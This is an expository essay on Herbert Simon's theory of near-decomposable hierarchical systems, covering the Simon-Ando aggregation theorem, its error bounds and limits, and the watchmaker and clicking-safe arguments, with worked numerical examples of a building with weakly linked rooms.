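# Near-decomposability and hierarchy in complex systems, and what they mean for prediction, modelling and AI

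## What hierarchy and near-decomposability mean

In a nearly decomposable system, interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. People in a company, for example, talk mostly to others in their own department, and the atoms in a water molecule are bound to each other much more strongly than the molecule is to its neighbours. The pattern often repeats at several levels, with small parts inside larger ones. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the idea its classic form. Simon wanted to know whether complex systems in physics, biology and society have anything worthwhile in common, though he acknowledged at the outset that one could hardly expect it.

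Herbert Simon used "complex system" to mean, roughly, a large number of parts that interact in a way that is not simple. Someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out what the whole will do. Its behaviour may follow from the parts in principle, but the calculation may be more than anyone can carry out. If the system is nearly decomposable, that calculation is much shorter.

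The ecologist Simon Levin, introducing a reprint of the paper in *The Architect of Complexity*, identifies four notions that it interweaves: complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. The last three are distinct, though later writers have often used them interchangeably. A single example helps to show the differences.

### The building

The example comes from a 1961 paper by Simon and the economist Albert Ando. In it, a building's outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let through much more. A thermometer hangs in every cubicle, and at the start the readings differ widely across the building.

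Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal from one another. Several days later, the whole building is at almost one temperature. This pattern of fast settling within the parts and slow change between them is called timescale separation. Once each room has settled, an observer needs only one thermometer per room to follow everything that happens afterwards. The room's single reading is an aggregate variable, which is one number, such as an average or a total, that stands for the state of a whole subsystem. A subsystem is a group of elements treated as a single part of something larger.

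Coupling means how strongly a change in one part changes another. In the building it is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles for each degree of difference between them. Take six cubicles in a row, three in room A and three in room B, and write down the coupling of every pair:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | · | large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | large | · | large | 0 | 0 | 0 |
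| **A3** | 0 | large | · | small | 0 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0 | small | · | large | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | large | · | large |
| **B3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | large | · |

Cubicles without a common wall exchange no heat directly, so their entries are zero. All the large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon writes ε for the upper bound on the outside entries and calls a table of this form a nearly decomposable matrix. The blocks are visible only because the table lists the cubicles room by room. If the cubicles were listed in random order, the same numbers would look scattered, and someone without a floor plan would have to find the rooms by rearranging rows and columns. Real systems pose a similar problem, because their groupings are rarely known in advance.

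They also leave the choice of ε to the observer. In chemistry, typical covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10. An observer who sets ε just below the strength of a covalent bond treats each molecule as a separate part. If ε is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules held together by hydrogen bonds count as one part. The boundaries between parts therefore depend on how good an approximation the observer wants, even though the forces are real.

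### Two propositions, and a scale

Simon summed up the behaviour of such systems in two propositions: each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Both propositions follow mathematically from the form of the matrix.

Suppose the three cubicles of room A start at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. For the first hours, we can predict their temperatures quite well without knowing the temperatures in room B. By the end of the week, room B has received nearly the same heat as if all three cubicles had started at 20, because the heat it receives depends on room A's average temperature and hardly at all on how temperatures vary between the cubicles.

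Weak coupling matters in the long run, although it can easily seem negligible. In the building, the small heat flows through the room walls eventually even out all temperature differences between rooms, so they determine the temperature every room ends up at. Predictions that treat these flows as zero will be about right for the same afternoon but badly wrong for the following week.

How far a system can be decomposed is therefore a matter of degree, which in the building depends on how well the walls insulate. If the walls between rooms insulate perfectly, each room settles at its own temperature and stays there, so the building is fully decomposable. If those walls are as thin as the partitions, the rooms are no longer separate thermal units and one thermometer per room would not be enough at any stage, so the building is non-decomposable. Near-decomposability covers a range between these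 extremes. Simon's physical example is a gas. In a rare gas, the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces inside them, so each molecule can be treated as if it were alone. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules are still weak but no longer negligible. Research on the mind and brain has adopted the same scale. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a range from "aggregate" systems, which can be decomposed completely, to "integrated" ones, which cannot be decomposed at all, and attributes this view to Simon and to the philosophers Wimsatt, Bechtel and Richardson.

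The building example favours the theory because heat flow is proportional to the difference in temperature, so a small coefficient always means a small flow. Many real links are not proportional in this way. A faint signal can trip a switch, for example. The philosopher Paul Cilliers made this point in an introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*. He wrote that real systems are not neatly nested like Russian dolls, since connections cut across the levels, and that because these connections are nonlinear, their effects are difficult to predict in any general way. He found Simon's hope that they matter less "a little optimistic", and preferred to call complex systems decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. That description is too vague to test, but his concern about nonlinear connections is sound, because a measured coupling of 0.01 is reassuring only if it stays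 that low when the system is under strain.

### Hierarchy without a boss

Simon used "hierarchy" for any system made up of subsystems that themselves consist of subsystems, down to some lowest level. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, in which a hierarchy has somebody at the top. He kept "formal hierarchy" for the special case in which each unit has a boss. Organs, for example, are made up of tissues, and tissues of cells, but no organ gives orders as a manager does. Even in a company, he remarked, the formal hierarchy exists only on paper, and its members deal with one another in many other ways.

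Researchers choose the lowest level for convenience. An astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary, and a biologist may treat a cell or a protein molecule that way. The parts of a cell are visible, but finding the groups in a society requires charting who talks to whom and looking for dense clusters, because where people live may be a poor guide to who interacts. Nerve cells and telephone wires both allow strong, specific interaction over long distances, so closely coupled parts may be far apart.

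The span of a system is the number of subsystems it divides into at a given level, by analogy with the number of people who report to one manager. A system with a very wide span is flat. A diamond is a hierarchy on this definition, since it is made of carbon atoms, which are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. It is extremely flat, however, because there is no limit on the number of atoms in the crystal.

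Span depends on whether parts use up their capacity to join when they combine. Two oxygen atoms that bond with each other have no bonds left, so the molecule grows no further. A chain of carbon atoms always has two free ends, so it can grow indefinitely. Elements that can form a few strong bonds and some weak ones will combine until the strong bonds run out, and the weak bonds will then link the resulting clumps. In a water molecule, for example, the covalent bonds are all taken, but the uneven electric charge still lets the molecule interact weakly with dissolved salts. This gives a physical reason to expect strong coupling inside parts and weak coupling between them. In societies, the limit is time, since a person can carry on only one conversation at a time and be friends with only so many people.

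Lower levels also change faster than higher ones. According to figures Simon collected, the surface of an atomic nucleus vibrates at least a hundred million times faster than a molecule does. He thought organisations probably follow the same rule, with senior executives planning further ahead than junior ones, but the only support he gave was that people generally believe this.

### Properties that come apart

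Hierarchy is about how parts nest inside one another, and near-decomposability is about how strongly they interact. A diamond has some hierarchy, since its atoms have parts of their own, but little near-decomposability at the level of the crystal, because each atom bonds equally strongly to its neighbours and no weaker bonds separate one block of atoms from the next. Fifty firms that sell unrelated products in unrelated markets show the reverse. If we treat each firm as a single unit, the group is fully decomposable, but it has only one level and so hardly any hierarchy.

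Modularity is harder to define because usage varies. A note on management research, *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence*, equates it with full decomposability, or almost no interdependence, whereas in Simon's systems some interdependence always remains. It is more useful to define a module as a subsystem that people can study, change or replace with little effect on the rest, and modularity as the degree to which a system divides into modules. The interface, the limited set of channels through which one module affects another, is usually what makes replacement possible.

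How strongly a part is coupled to the rest of a system does not determine how easily it can be replaced. The bulb in a torch is strongly coupled to the battery, since it goes dark the instant the current stops. Yet anyone can swap the bulb, because it connects to the rest of the torch at two metal contacts of standard size. A ground-floor room in Simon's building is only weakly coupled to its neighbours in terms of heat, but removing it would bring down the floor above.

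The room example also shows that a system is nearly decomposable with respect to a particular kind of interaction, in this case heat and not weight. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, applies the same point to networks, arguing that a system usually has several kinds of interaction and so needs several network models, one for each problem. Yang also distinguishes the structure of a nearly decomposable system (strong links within parts, weaker ones between them) from its behaviour (independence in the short run, aggregate dependence in the long run). In Simon's theory the structure implies the behaviour, but in practice researchers often measure only the structure and assume the behaviour.

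Yang warns that the matrix of a real system usually lacks the clear blocks of the building example, and proposes sorting the links by order of magnitude. The strongest links define the smallest clusters. The analyst then treats each cluster as a single point and uses the next-strongest links to join these points into larger clusters, repeating this until one cluster remains. The analyst sets the cut-offs between magnitudes using knowledge of the field and the accuracy needed for the problem, so two competent analysts could find different hierarchies in the same data. Yang accepts this, and recommends the method for practical problems rather than for scientific discovery.

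### The empty world hypothesis

Simon generalised near-decomposability into what he called the "empty world hypothesis", which says that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, and that a tolerable description of reality needs only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions. A thousand parts, for example, form 499,500 pairs. Suppose the parts come in 100 groups of ten, and those groups in ten larger groups of ten, which together make up the whole system. If only pairs within the same group need separate treatment, with each smaller group counted as a single member of the larger one, 4,995 pairs remain, or one in a hundred.

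Scientists routinely rely on this simplification. A chemist studying how two large molecules interact does not usually track the interactions between every nucleus in one and every nucleus in the other. According to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), differences in speed isolate the levels from one another, so modern hierarchy theory generally uses only three: the level of interest, the one above and the one below.

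The physicist Walter Elsasser argued in 1958 that in a living organism, unlike a crystal, the effects of microscopic structure do not average out, and that the fine detail of protein molecules will eventually influence the cell at every level. Simon replied that the features of microstructure that govern slow development can be separated from those that govern fast metabolism. But that is true only if the cell is nearly decomposable, which is the point in dispute and has to be settled by measuring cells.

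Consumption is also an awkward case in Simon's own account of the economy. He observed that a commodity's price depends mainly on a few other commodities and a few aggregates, such as the average price level, so the economy looks nearly decomposable. But consumption has strong links to most of the other subsystems. Simon thought this required only a slight change to the theory, but it may require more. Consumption is a shared dependency, meaning that several apparently separate parts all rely on it, so trouble can spread through it to industries that never trade with each other.

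### What people claim for such systems

Simon's boldest claim is that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though he conceded that they are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems. Forty years later, in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) wrote that all multicelled organisms appear to be nearly decomposable, which he now defined as having much faster interaction within components than between them, at any level. Measurements of coupling in organisms, ecosystems, software and economies bear directly on whether such systems are common. His parable of two watchmakers and later simulations of evolution bear on why they might be. Simon also questioned whether the hierarchy lies in the world or in what we are able to see of it.

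A further claim is that this structure makes systems understandable and therefore predictable. Predictability needs separate evidence, because someone can understand how each room's temperature settles and still misjudge the building's temperature next week if nobody has measured how much heat passes through the walls. Mathematical analysis can show how large the error from ignoring weak links may grow. Blackouts and financial crises, in which failure spreads between parts that seemed separate, show what happens when links are stronger than people thought. Forecasting experiments can compare predictions assembled from the parts with predictions made directly for the whole.

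A further claim, that designers should build systems this way, does not follow from the others. A structure that evolves quickly need not perform best once it exists, and a design that is easy to repair may be slower or more expensive to run. The relevant evidence comes from comparing more and less modular designs in software and firms, and now in AI, where researchers can test several cooperating models against a single model on the same task.

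## Mathematical results on when a system can be split into parts

Simon's two propositions, short-run independence and long-run dependence through aggregates, rest on a theorem about matrices. Ando and Simon proved it in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) for systems whose state at each step is a linear function of their state one step earlier. The building's temperatures, read once an hour, behave this way. A Markov chain does too. It is a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. The entries of its matrix are probabilities, and each row sums to one.

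### What the theorem states

The theorem applies when the matrix, Q, can be written as Q = Q* + εC. Q* has square blocks along its diagonal, one for each subsystem, and zeros everywhere else, so it describes subsystems that do not interact. C adds links between the subsystems, and the small number ε sets the strength of those links.

The proof breaks the system's motion into patterns. Each pattern keeps its shape from one step to the next while its size changes by a fixed factor, called its eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.2 loses four fifths of its size at every step and soon vanishes. One with an eigenvalue of 0.98 lasts a long time, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 never fades. In a Markov chain made of unconnected blocks, each block has one pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, which is that block's equilibrium. When weak links join the blocks, one eigenvalue stays at 1 and belongs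 to the equilibrium of the whole system. The others that equalled 1 fall just below it. The remaining eigenvalues, which govern settling inside the blocks, barely change.

Ando and Simon showed that, for any tolerance, a small enough nonzero ε guarantees that the fast patterns of Q differ from those of Q* by less than that tolerance. It also guarantees that the slow patterns have nearly the same proportions inside each block as that block would have at its own equilibrium.

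From this they derived four stages, which the computer scientist Courtois set out for Markov chains in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models* (1971). In the first stage, each subsystem moves towards its own equilibrium almost as if it were alone. In the second, the subsystems have settled and the links between them have not yet had much effect. In the third, the subsystems drift relative to one another, while the proportions inside each stay nearly fixed. In the fourth, the whole system settles. The time the subsystems take to settle individually does not depend on ε, but the second stage lasts longer and longer as ε shrinks.

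*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same sequence in terms of multiplying Q by itself many times. After a few multiplications, all the rows within a diagonal block are nearly identical. After many more, the rows in the blocks above and below it have become multiples of those rows.

### Four cubicles in two rooms

Take a building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each. Every hour, 0.4 of the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room passes from the warmer to the cooler. The only link between the rooms joins A2 to B1, and its strength is 0.02. The matrix is:

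| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

To reduce this to a model with one number per room, we need the rate at which heat passes between whole rooms. Courtois's general method is to add up each element's links to the other block, then average these sums, weighting each element by its share of its own block's equilibrium. Here A1 has no link to room B and A2 has a link of 0.02. The two cubicles have equal shares, so the average is 0.01. The aggregate matrix therefore has 0.99 on its diagonal and 0.01 off it. If the system were instead a person moving between cubicles, who was in A2 for three quarters of the time they spent in room A, the rate from room A to room B would be 0.015.

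Suppose A1 starts at 40 degrees, A2 at 20 and both cubicles in room B at 10. The full model and the two-room model then give these temperatures:

| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Room A, two-room model | Room B, two-room model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 29.8 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 29.2 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 29.4 | 10.6 |
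| 35 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| 200 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Within three hours, the cubicles in each room differ by less than a degree in temperature, while the rooms still differ by about 19 degrees. From then on, the two-room model is never off by more than half a degree.

The eigenvalues of the full matrix are 1, 0.9805, 0.2 and 0.1795. Once the cubicles have settled, 0.9805 is the share of the temperature difference between the rooms that remains after each hour, so the difference takes about 35.2 hours to halve. In the two-room model the share is 0.98 and the difference halves in 34.3 hours. The two-room model overstates the leak because all the heat leaves room A through A2, which is slightly cooler than the room's average.

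If the link is ten times stronger, at 0.2, the full model gives a survival of 0.847 an hour and the two-room model gives 0.80. The two-room model therefore predicts a half-life of 3.1 hours instead of 4.2, which is about a quarter too short. It still gets the direction and rough speed right, which may be enough for some purposes, but it is too inaccurate for scheduling the heating.

### How weak is weak enough

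The theorem guarantees that some ε is small enough but doesn't specify a value. In *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, Fisher and Ando (1962) explained that "sufficiently weak" depends on the standard of approximation the analyst wants, and that the theorem holds for any standard short of exactness.

In the example, suppose we accept errors of one part in ten. The fast patterns shrink to a tenth of their original size in about an hour and a half, while the slow pattern takes more than five hours to lose a tenth of its own. In between is a quiet interval of nearly four hours, when the rooms have settled and the link has barely mattered. If we accept errors of only one part in a hundred, there is no quiet interval, because the fast patterns take almost three hours to shrink to a hundredth, and by then the slow one has lost more than five per cent. For a quiet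 interval to exist at that accuracy, the link would have to be no stronger than about 0.0035.

How much coupling between blocks is tolerable also depends on the rate of exchange within them. If the link stays at 0.02 but thicker partitions cut the exchange within each room from 0.4 to 0.04, the two-room model still predicts a half-life of 34.3 hours, but the true figure is now 45. In this building, the proportional error in the leak depends only on the ratio of the link to the exchange within rooms, so a link of 0.02 with an exchange of 0.04 causes the same proportional error as a link of 0.2 with an exchange of 0.4.

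Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed in general that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the largest coupling between blocks, on how sensitive each block's own equilibrium is to small changes, and on how close each block is to splitting into smaller blocks. A room nearly divided by a solid partition, for example, is poorly described by a single temperature, however good its outer walls. Laurent Truffet's *Near complete decomposability* (1997) summarises the result as an error of order ε, so halving the coupling roughly halves the error. However, the constant multiplying ε may be large, and it depends on how the blocks behave internally. Establishing that departments or brain regions are nearly decomposable therefore requires measuring how quickly each one settles, as well as how weak the links between them are.

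### Influence that runs mostly one way

Many systems have strong links in one direction and weak ones in the other. A large economy may strongly affect a small neighbour's prices, while the neighbour has almost no effect on it. The matrix then has large entries on one side of the blocks and small ones on the other, so the original theorem does not apply.

Ando and the economist Franklin Fisher extended it to this case. In the short run, the analyst can ignore the weak feedback and treat the influence as one-way. In the long run the feedback matters, but mostly through an aggregate for each subsystem. Fisher and Ando used arms races as an illustration, in which countries in one race may also respond to weapons held in another. They thought the division of science into disciplines relies on a similar approximation, since each discipline takes as given the variables that another one studies.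 (Writers in this tradition reserve "nearly decomposable" for the one-way case and call Simon's building "nearly completely decomposable".)

### Several levels, and a use in computing

The method can be extended beyond two levels. Rooms that have settled can serve as the elements of floors, and floors as the elements of buildings. Courtois showed that one level stops behaving as a set of separate parts at the same time as the next level up starts moving towards its own equilibrium. The analysis goes from the bottom level to the top, then back down by multiplying probabilities. For example, the chance that a wandering person is in cubicle A2 is the chance of being in room A times the chance of being in A2 given room A.

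Courtois wanted the method for computers that run several programs at once, with each program queuing for the processor, the memory or the disk. A system with twenty programs and ten such resources has about ten million states. When the resources differ enough in speed, and programs rarely pass between the fast and the slow ones, an analyst can split the system into a hierarchy of simple queues and solve them one at a time. Courtois argued that computer memory inherently has this form, because each level of storage is much slower than the one above it.

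In the same work, Courtois found that the long-run behaviour of such a machine could be stable or unstable. Past a critical load, congestion lowers the processor's efficiency, so programs finish more slowly and congestion grows further. He could see this instability only because the decomposition gave him an accurate aggregate model. Someone who studied the processor and the memory separately, each under a steady load, would have missed it.

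### Exact lumping

Some systems can be aggregated with no error. A Markov chain can if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups, and such a chain is called lumpable. Our two-room example is not lumpable, because A1 has no link to room B and A2 has one of 0.02.

Yet a different grouping of the same building passes, with the two outer cubicles, A1 and B2, in one group and the two inner ones, A2 and B1, in the other. Each cubicle exchanges 0.4 with the other group. The two group averages therefore follow an exact law that depends only on those averages, and the difference between them shrinks to a fifth of its size every hour. In the table it falls from 10 degrees to 2 in the first hour. This holds however strong the link between the rooms is, because it follows from the building's symmetry.

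The groups are strongly coupled and straddle the rooms, so they aren't subsystems in Simon's sense, and they can't be used to find out which room is warmer. But they show that a system can have accurate aggregate variables without weakly coupled parts. For this reason, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues treat decomposition and aggregation as independent properties in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*. Even in a nearly decomposable system, the two properties hold at different times. In the first hours, the rooms evolve separately but need two thermometers each. After several days, one thermometer per room is enough, but the rooms no longer evolve separately.

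Perfect aggregation is rare in practice. In *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, the demographer Rogers (1976) wrote that its conditions are very severe and almost never met, but he still found them useful as a guide to which variables to combine. His example was an imagined projection of the populations, by age, of 265 American metropolitan areas.

### Error bounds that a computer can calculate

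Aggregation is normally approximate, so it helps to know how large the error can get in a given model. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, derived a bound that does not assume weak links. One can take a step in the small model and then spread the result over the full set of states, or spread first and then take the step in the full model. The largest mismatch between the two results is the most error that a single step can add, so after k steps the total error is at most the initial error plus k times that mismatch. If the mismatch is zero, a small model that starts exact stays exact.

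When the two rooms are modelled as a Markov chain, the mismatch is 0.02 per hour. Suppose the wandering person is equally likely to start in either cubicle of room A, and measure the error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all four cubicles. After 35 hours the guaranteed upper limit on the error is 0.70, while the actual error is about 0.013. After 100 hours the limit reaches 2, the largest error possible, so it is no longer informative. The limit is pessimistic here because it is calculated as if errors only accumulate, whereas most of them fade as the rooms settle.

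Michel and Siegle proved that their type of bound cannot be improved in general, because some chains reach it. Tighter bounds therefore have to use more information about the particular system. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026) does this by computing two bounds for each block, one on its average error and one on how unevenly the error is spread inside it. Each bound affects the other over time, much as the small difference between A1 and A2 changes the rate at which room A loses heat.

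The variables of a reduced model can be weighted mixtures of all the original states instead of groups of states. Sonnentag (2025) built small models of this kind in a bachelor's thesis supervised by Siegle, *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*. They sometimes worked where a method based on lumping found nothing usable, though they took much longer to compute. They are also harder to interpret, because no variable corresponds to any part of the system.

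### One part at a time

Simon and Ando's theorem requires every element of the system to belong to exactly one block, and the slowest block to settle before much leaks out of the leakiest one. In *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) argued that there is little reason to expect large, varied networks to be so uniform. They proposed a test that can be applied to one group of elements without considering how the rest of the network divides.

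A walker starts somewhere inside the group and moves at random along the links. Retention is the probability that the walker has not left by a given time. Mixing measures how little its position at that time depends on where it started, if it has stayed inside. Both run from 0 to 1, and the group's severability is their average. Mixing rises with time and retention falls, so a good group has high severability at some intermediate time. Before that time, the group's effect on the rest of the network is negligible, and after it a single aggregate variable can stand for the group. If all the groups in a network settle at comparable speeds, the result reduces to Simon and Ando's.

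Yu and colleagues tried this on a standard test model of a power grid, made of three copies of a smaller grid joined by a few extra lines. The method found the three copies from local information. A simulation of the grid behaved much as before when the researchers replaced one copy with a single variable, but not when they replaced an arbitrary piece in the same way. The copies had severabilities of 0.75 to 0.81 and the arbitrary pieces 0.61 to 0.65, a smaller gap than the difference in the simulation results would suggest.

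The local test also lets groups overlap and leaves some elements in no group, which suits people who belong to several social circles. The groups may therefore not divide the whole system into separate parts. An engineer can use one group to simplify a region of the grid but cannot assume that the rest of the grid splits equally well.

### Where the theorem stops

These results assume that effects are proportional to causes. Fisher and Ando stated that the theorems were strictly known to hold only for linear relations, though Fisher had by then extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems. A threshold breaks this assumption. Suppose a cooler in cubicle B1 switches on at 15 degrees. In the table, B1 starts at 10 degrees and reaches 15 after 35 hours, so the link of 0.02 is enough to start the cooler. The cooler's effect from then on does not depend on the size of ε.

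The economist Kelejian (1980), in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Nonlinear Equations*, also pointed out that if the relations between individual variables are nonlinear, there may be no relation that connects only their totals. For example, two regions with the same average income may spend differently because one of them is more unequal. A change of variables can sometimes make the method usable. Shpak and colleagues wanted to apply it to evolving populations, where each type's share depends on the average fitness of all the others. They obtained linear equations by counting individuals instead of shares, but this works only for organisms with a single set of chromosomes. The power grid is nonlinear too, and the random walk that Yu and colleagues used matches it only for small disturbances.

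Feedback near the edge of stability causes a different problem, which can arise even in a linear system. Suppose a disturbance in each of two subsystems would shrink by one per cent a month if the subsystem were left alone, but each also passes on two per cent of its disturbance to the other. A disturbance that they share then grows by one per cent a month. After 100 months it is 2.7 times its original size, whereas separate models of the subsystems predict that it has shrunk to little more than a third. An aggregate model that includes the link predicts the growth, but only if someone has measured the link accurately, since an estimate of 0.5 per cent would make the model predict decay instead. The same sensitivity affects forecasts of AI progress if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Rahn (1983), in *Some Dynamic Effects of the Aggregation of Generic Model Systems*, gave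 physical examples of collective behaviour that is missing from a model built by lumping the components together, such as instabilities in plasmas and waves in chemical reactions.

The theorem also assumes that Q stays the same. If the door between the rooms opens on the second day, the link goes from 0.02 to 0.2 and the half-life of the difference drops from 35 hours to 4. This change can't be predicted from the first day's measurements. In power grids and financial markets, couplings tend to rise when the system is already under stress, which makes such changes matter more than if they happened at random.

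Finally, the theorem takes the blocks as given. Twenty elements can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways, so checking every division is impractical even for small systems. Michel and Siegle tested algorithms that look for groupings with low error bounds, and local searches such as Yu's don't require dividing the whole system. But these methods can miss a good grouping, so a failed search is only weak evidence that a system has no parts.

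### Coarse models without weakly coupled parts

Simon thought we can understand complex systems because they are nearly decomposable. The physicists Machta, Chachra, Transtrum and colleagues (2013) offered another explanation for why simple models so often work. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, they argued that most microscopic details have almost no effect on what we observe at larger scales, whether or not the system divides into parts.

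A random walk along a line of evenly spaced sites is a simple case. One walker moves one site left or right at each step, with equal chances. Another stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites in either direction, also with equal chances. After one step, the two are easy to tell apart. After 100 steps, both have a typical distance of ten sites from the start and nearly the same bell-shaped spread of positions, because over long periods only the average and variance of a step matter. The difference between the walkers fades even though the line has no blocks and every site is as strongly linked to the sites on its left as to those on its right.

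Machta and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of observations would determine each combination of a model's parameters. They analysed diffusion, the large-scale result of many random walks, and the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. At the Ising model's critical point, the temperature at which it is about to become magnetised, correlations extend over all distances and the grid does not split into nearly independent pieces at any scale. In both cases, when the observations were coarser, a few combinations of parameters still mattered and many hardly did. Researchers call models with this property "sloppy", and Machta and colleagues reported a similar pattern in models from many other sciences.

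Near-decomposability can make a model sloppy. In the two-room building, cutting the exchange within rooms by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3, changes the half-life of the difference only from 35.2 to 35.5 hours. Cutting the link between the rooms by a quarter raises it to 46.7 hours, so only the details inside the rooms are sloppy. Sloppiness also has other sources, including the averaging in the random walk and the symmetry behind exact lumping, so a coarse model that predicts well is weak evidence that the system has nearly independent parts. Showing that it does requires measuring the couplings, or disturbing one part and seeing how much the others change.

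The distinction matters most to people who want to do more than predict. A few numbers may be enough to forecast the magnetisation of an Ising grid at its critical point, but no block of the grid can be studied or replaced without regard to its surroundings. An engineer who wants to repair a system piece by piece needs the links between the pieces to be weak.

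## Why such systems might be common: the watchmaker argument and simulated evolution

Ando and Simon's theorem describes how a nearly decomposable system behaves, but it gives no reason to expect real systems to have that structure. Very few conceivable systems have it, so if it is common in nature, something must favour it. Herbert Simon's explanation was that a complex system forms much faster if it can form in stages, which he illustrated with a story about two watchmakers.

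### Hora and Tempus

Hora and Tempus both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them with orders. Tempus builds each watch in a single run. If he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora joins ten parts into a subassembly that holds together by itself, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current assembly, so his business prospers while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

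Simon supposed a one-in-a-hundred chance that the phone would ring while a watchmaker was adding a part. Hora completes 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes only one. But Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, against about five for Hora. Tempus finishes 44 of every million watches he starts, whereas Hora finishes nine in ten of his assemblies. Combining these ratios, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

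The exact figure is about half that. Let p be the chance of an interruption during one addition, and Eₙ the average number of additions needed to finish an assembly of n parts. The watchmaker must assemble n − 1 parts and then add one more, and with probability p an interruption during that last addition makes him start again. So Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ, which gives Eₙ = (q⁻ⁿ − 1)/p, where q = 1 − p. *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) obtains the same average from a general formula for the wait until an unbroken run of successes.

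With p at 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.32 million additions per watch. Hora needs 10.6 per assembly and about 1,174 per watch, so he is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's estimate of Hora's advantage was higher because he counted only five additions for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and take ten. At ten seconds per addition, Hora makes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs almost nine months of working day and night.

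The result depends heavily on how often the phone rings. This table gives the average number of additions per watch, with a further design that has only one level of subassemblies:

| Chance of interruption per addition | Tempus | Hora | 25 subassemblies of 40 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,025 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1,046 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 1,266 |
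| 1 in 50 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 1,587 |

At one interruption per 1,000 additions, Hora is only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. If interruptions are rarer than about one in 5,000 additions, Tempus is faster, because Hora must make 110 extra joins. The last column shows that a single level of subassemblies brings most of the benefit. The arithmetic therefore supports having some stable stopping points, but gives little support for many nested levels.

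Simon also suggested that the time a system takes to form grows with its number of levels, so many-celled organisms might have taken about as long to evolve from single cells as single cells took to evolve from large molecules. He offered this only as an illustration. The time depends on levels in this way only if all the subassemblies at a level form at the same time, as molecules in a solution can. Hora works alone, so his time grows with the number of parts.

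### The clicking safe

Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 50 attempts per dial and 500 in all.

The clicks help less when each one covers more dials. If the safe clicked only when two neighbouring dials were both right, the burglar would need about 5,000 attempts for each of five pairs, or 25,000 altogether. The clicks must also be reliable whatever the other dials are set to. If turning the third dial changed the correct setting of the first, the burglar could not leave the first dial alone after hearing it click.

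Simon used the safe to describe how people solve problems. Someone looking for a mathematical proof tries many paths and keeps the partial results that look like progress, which serve as stable subassemblies. Simon was unsure whether the watch or the safe was the better model of biological evolution. He thought the watch understates the advantage of working in stages, because its parts always come together in the right order, and that the safe may exaggerate it, because every arrangement of the dials is equally likely to be correct.

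### What the argument needs

Hora's method works only if stable subassemblies are physically possible. Whether ten parts hold together depends on the parts, and some complex things may have no stable halfway stage. Simon's historical example was the empire of Alexander the Great, who built it from existing states. When he died, it broke up into some of those states. Alexander found conquest much harder on the Scythian and Indian frontiers, where there were no large stable states to absorb. Simon called this example a fancy and left it to historians to judge.

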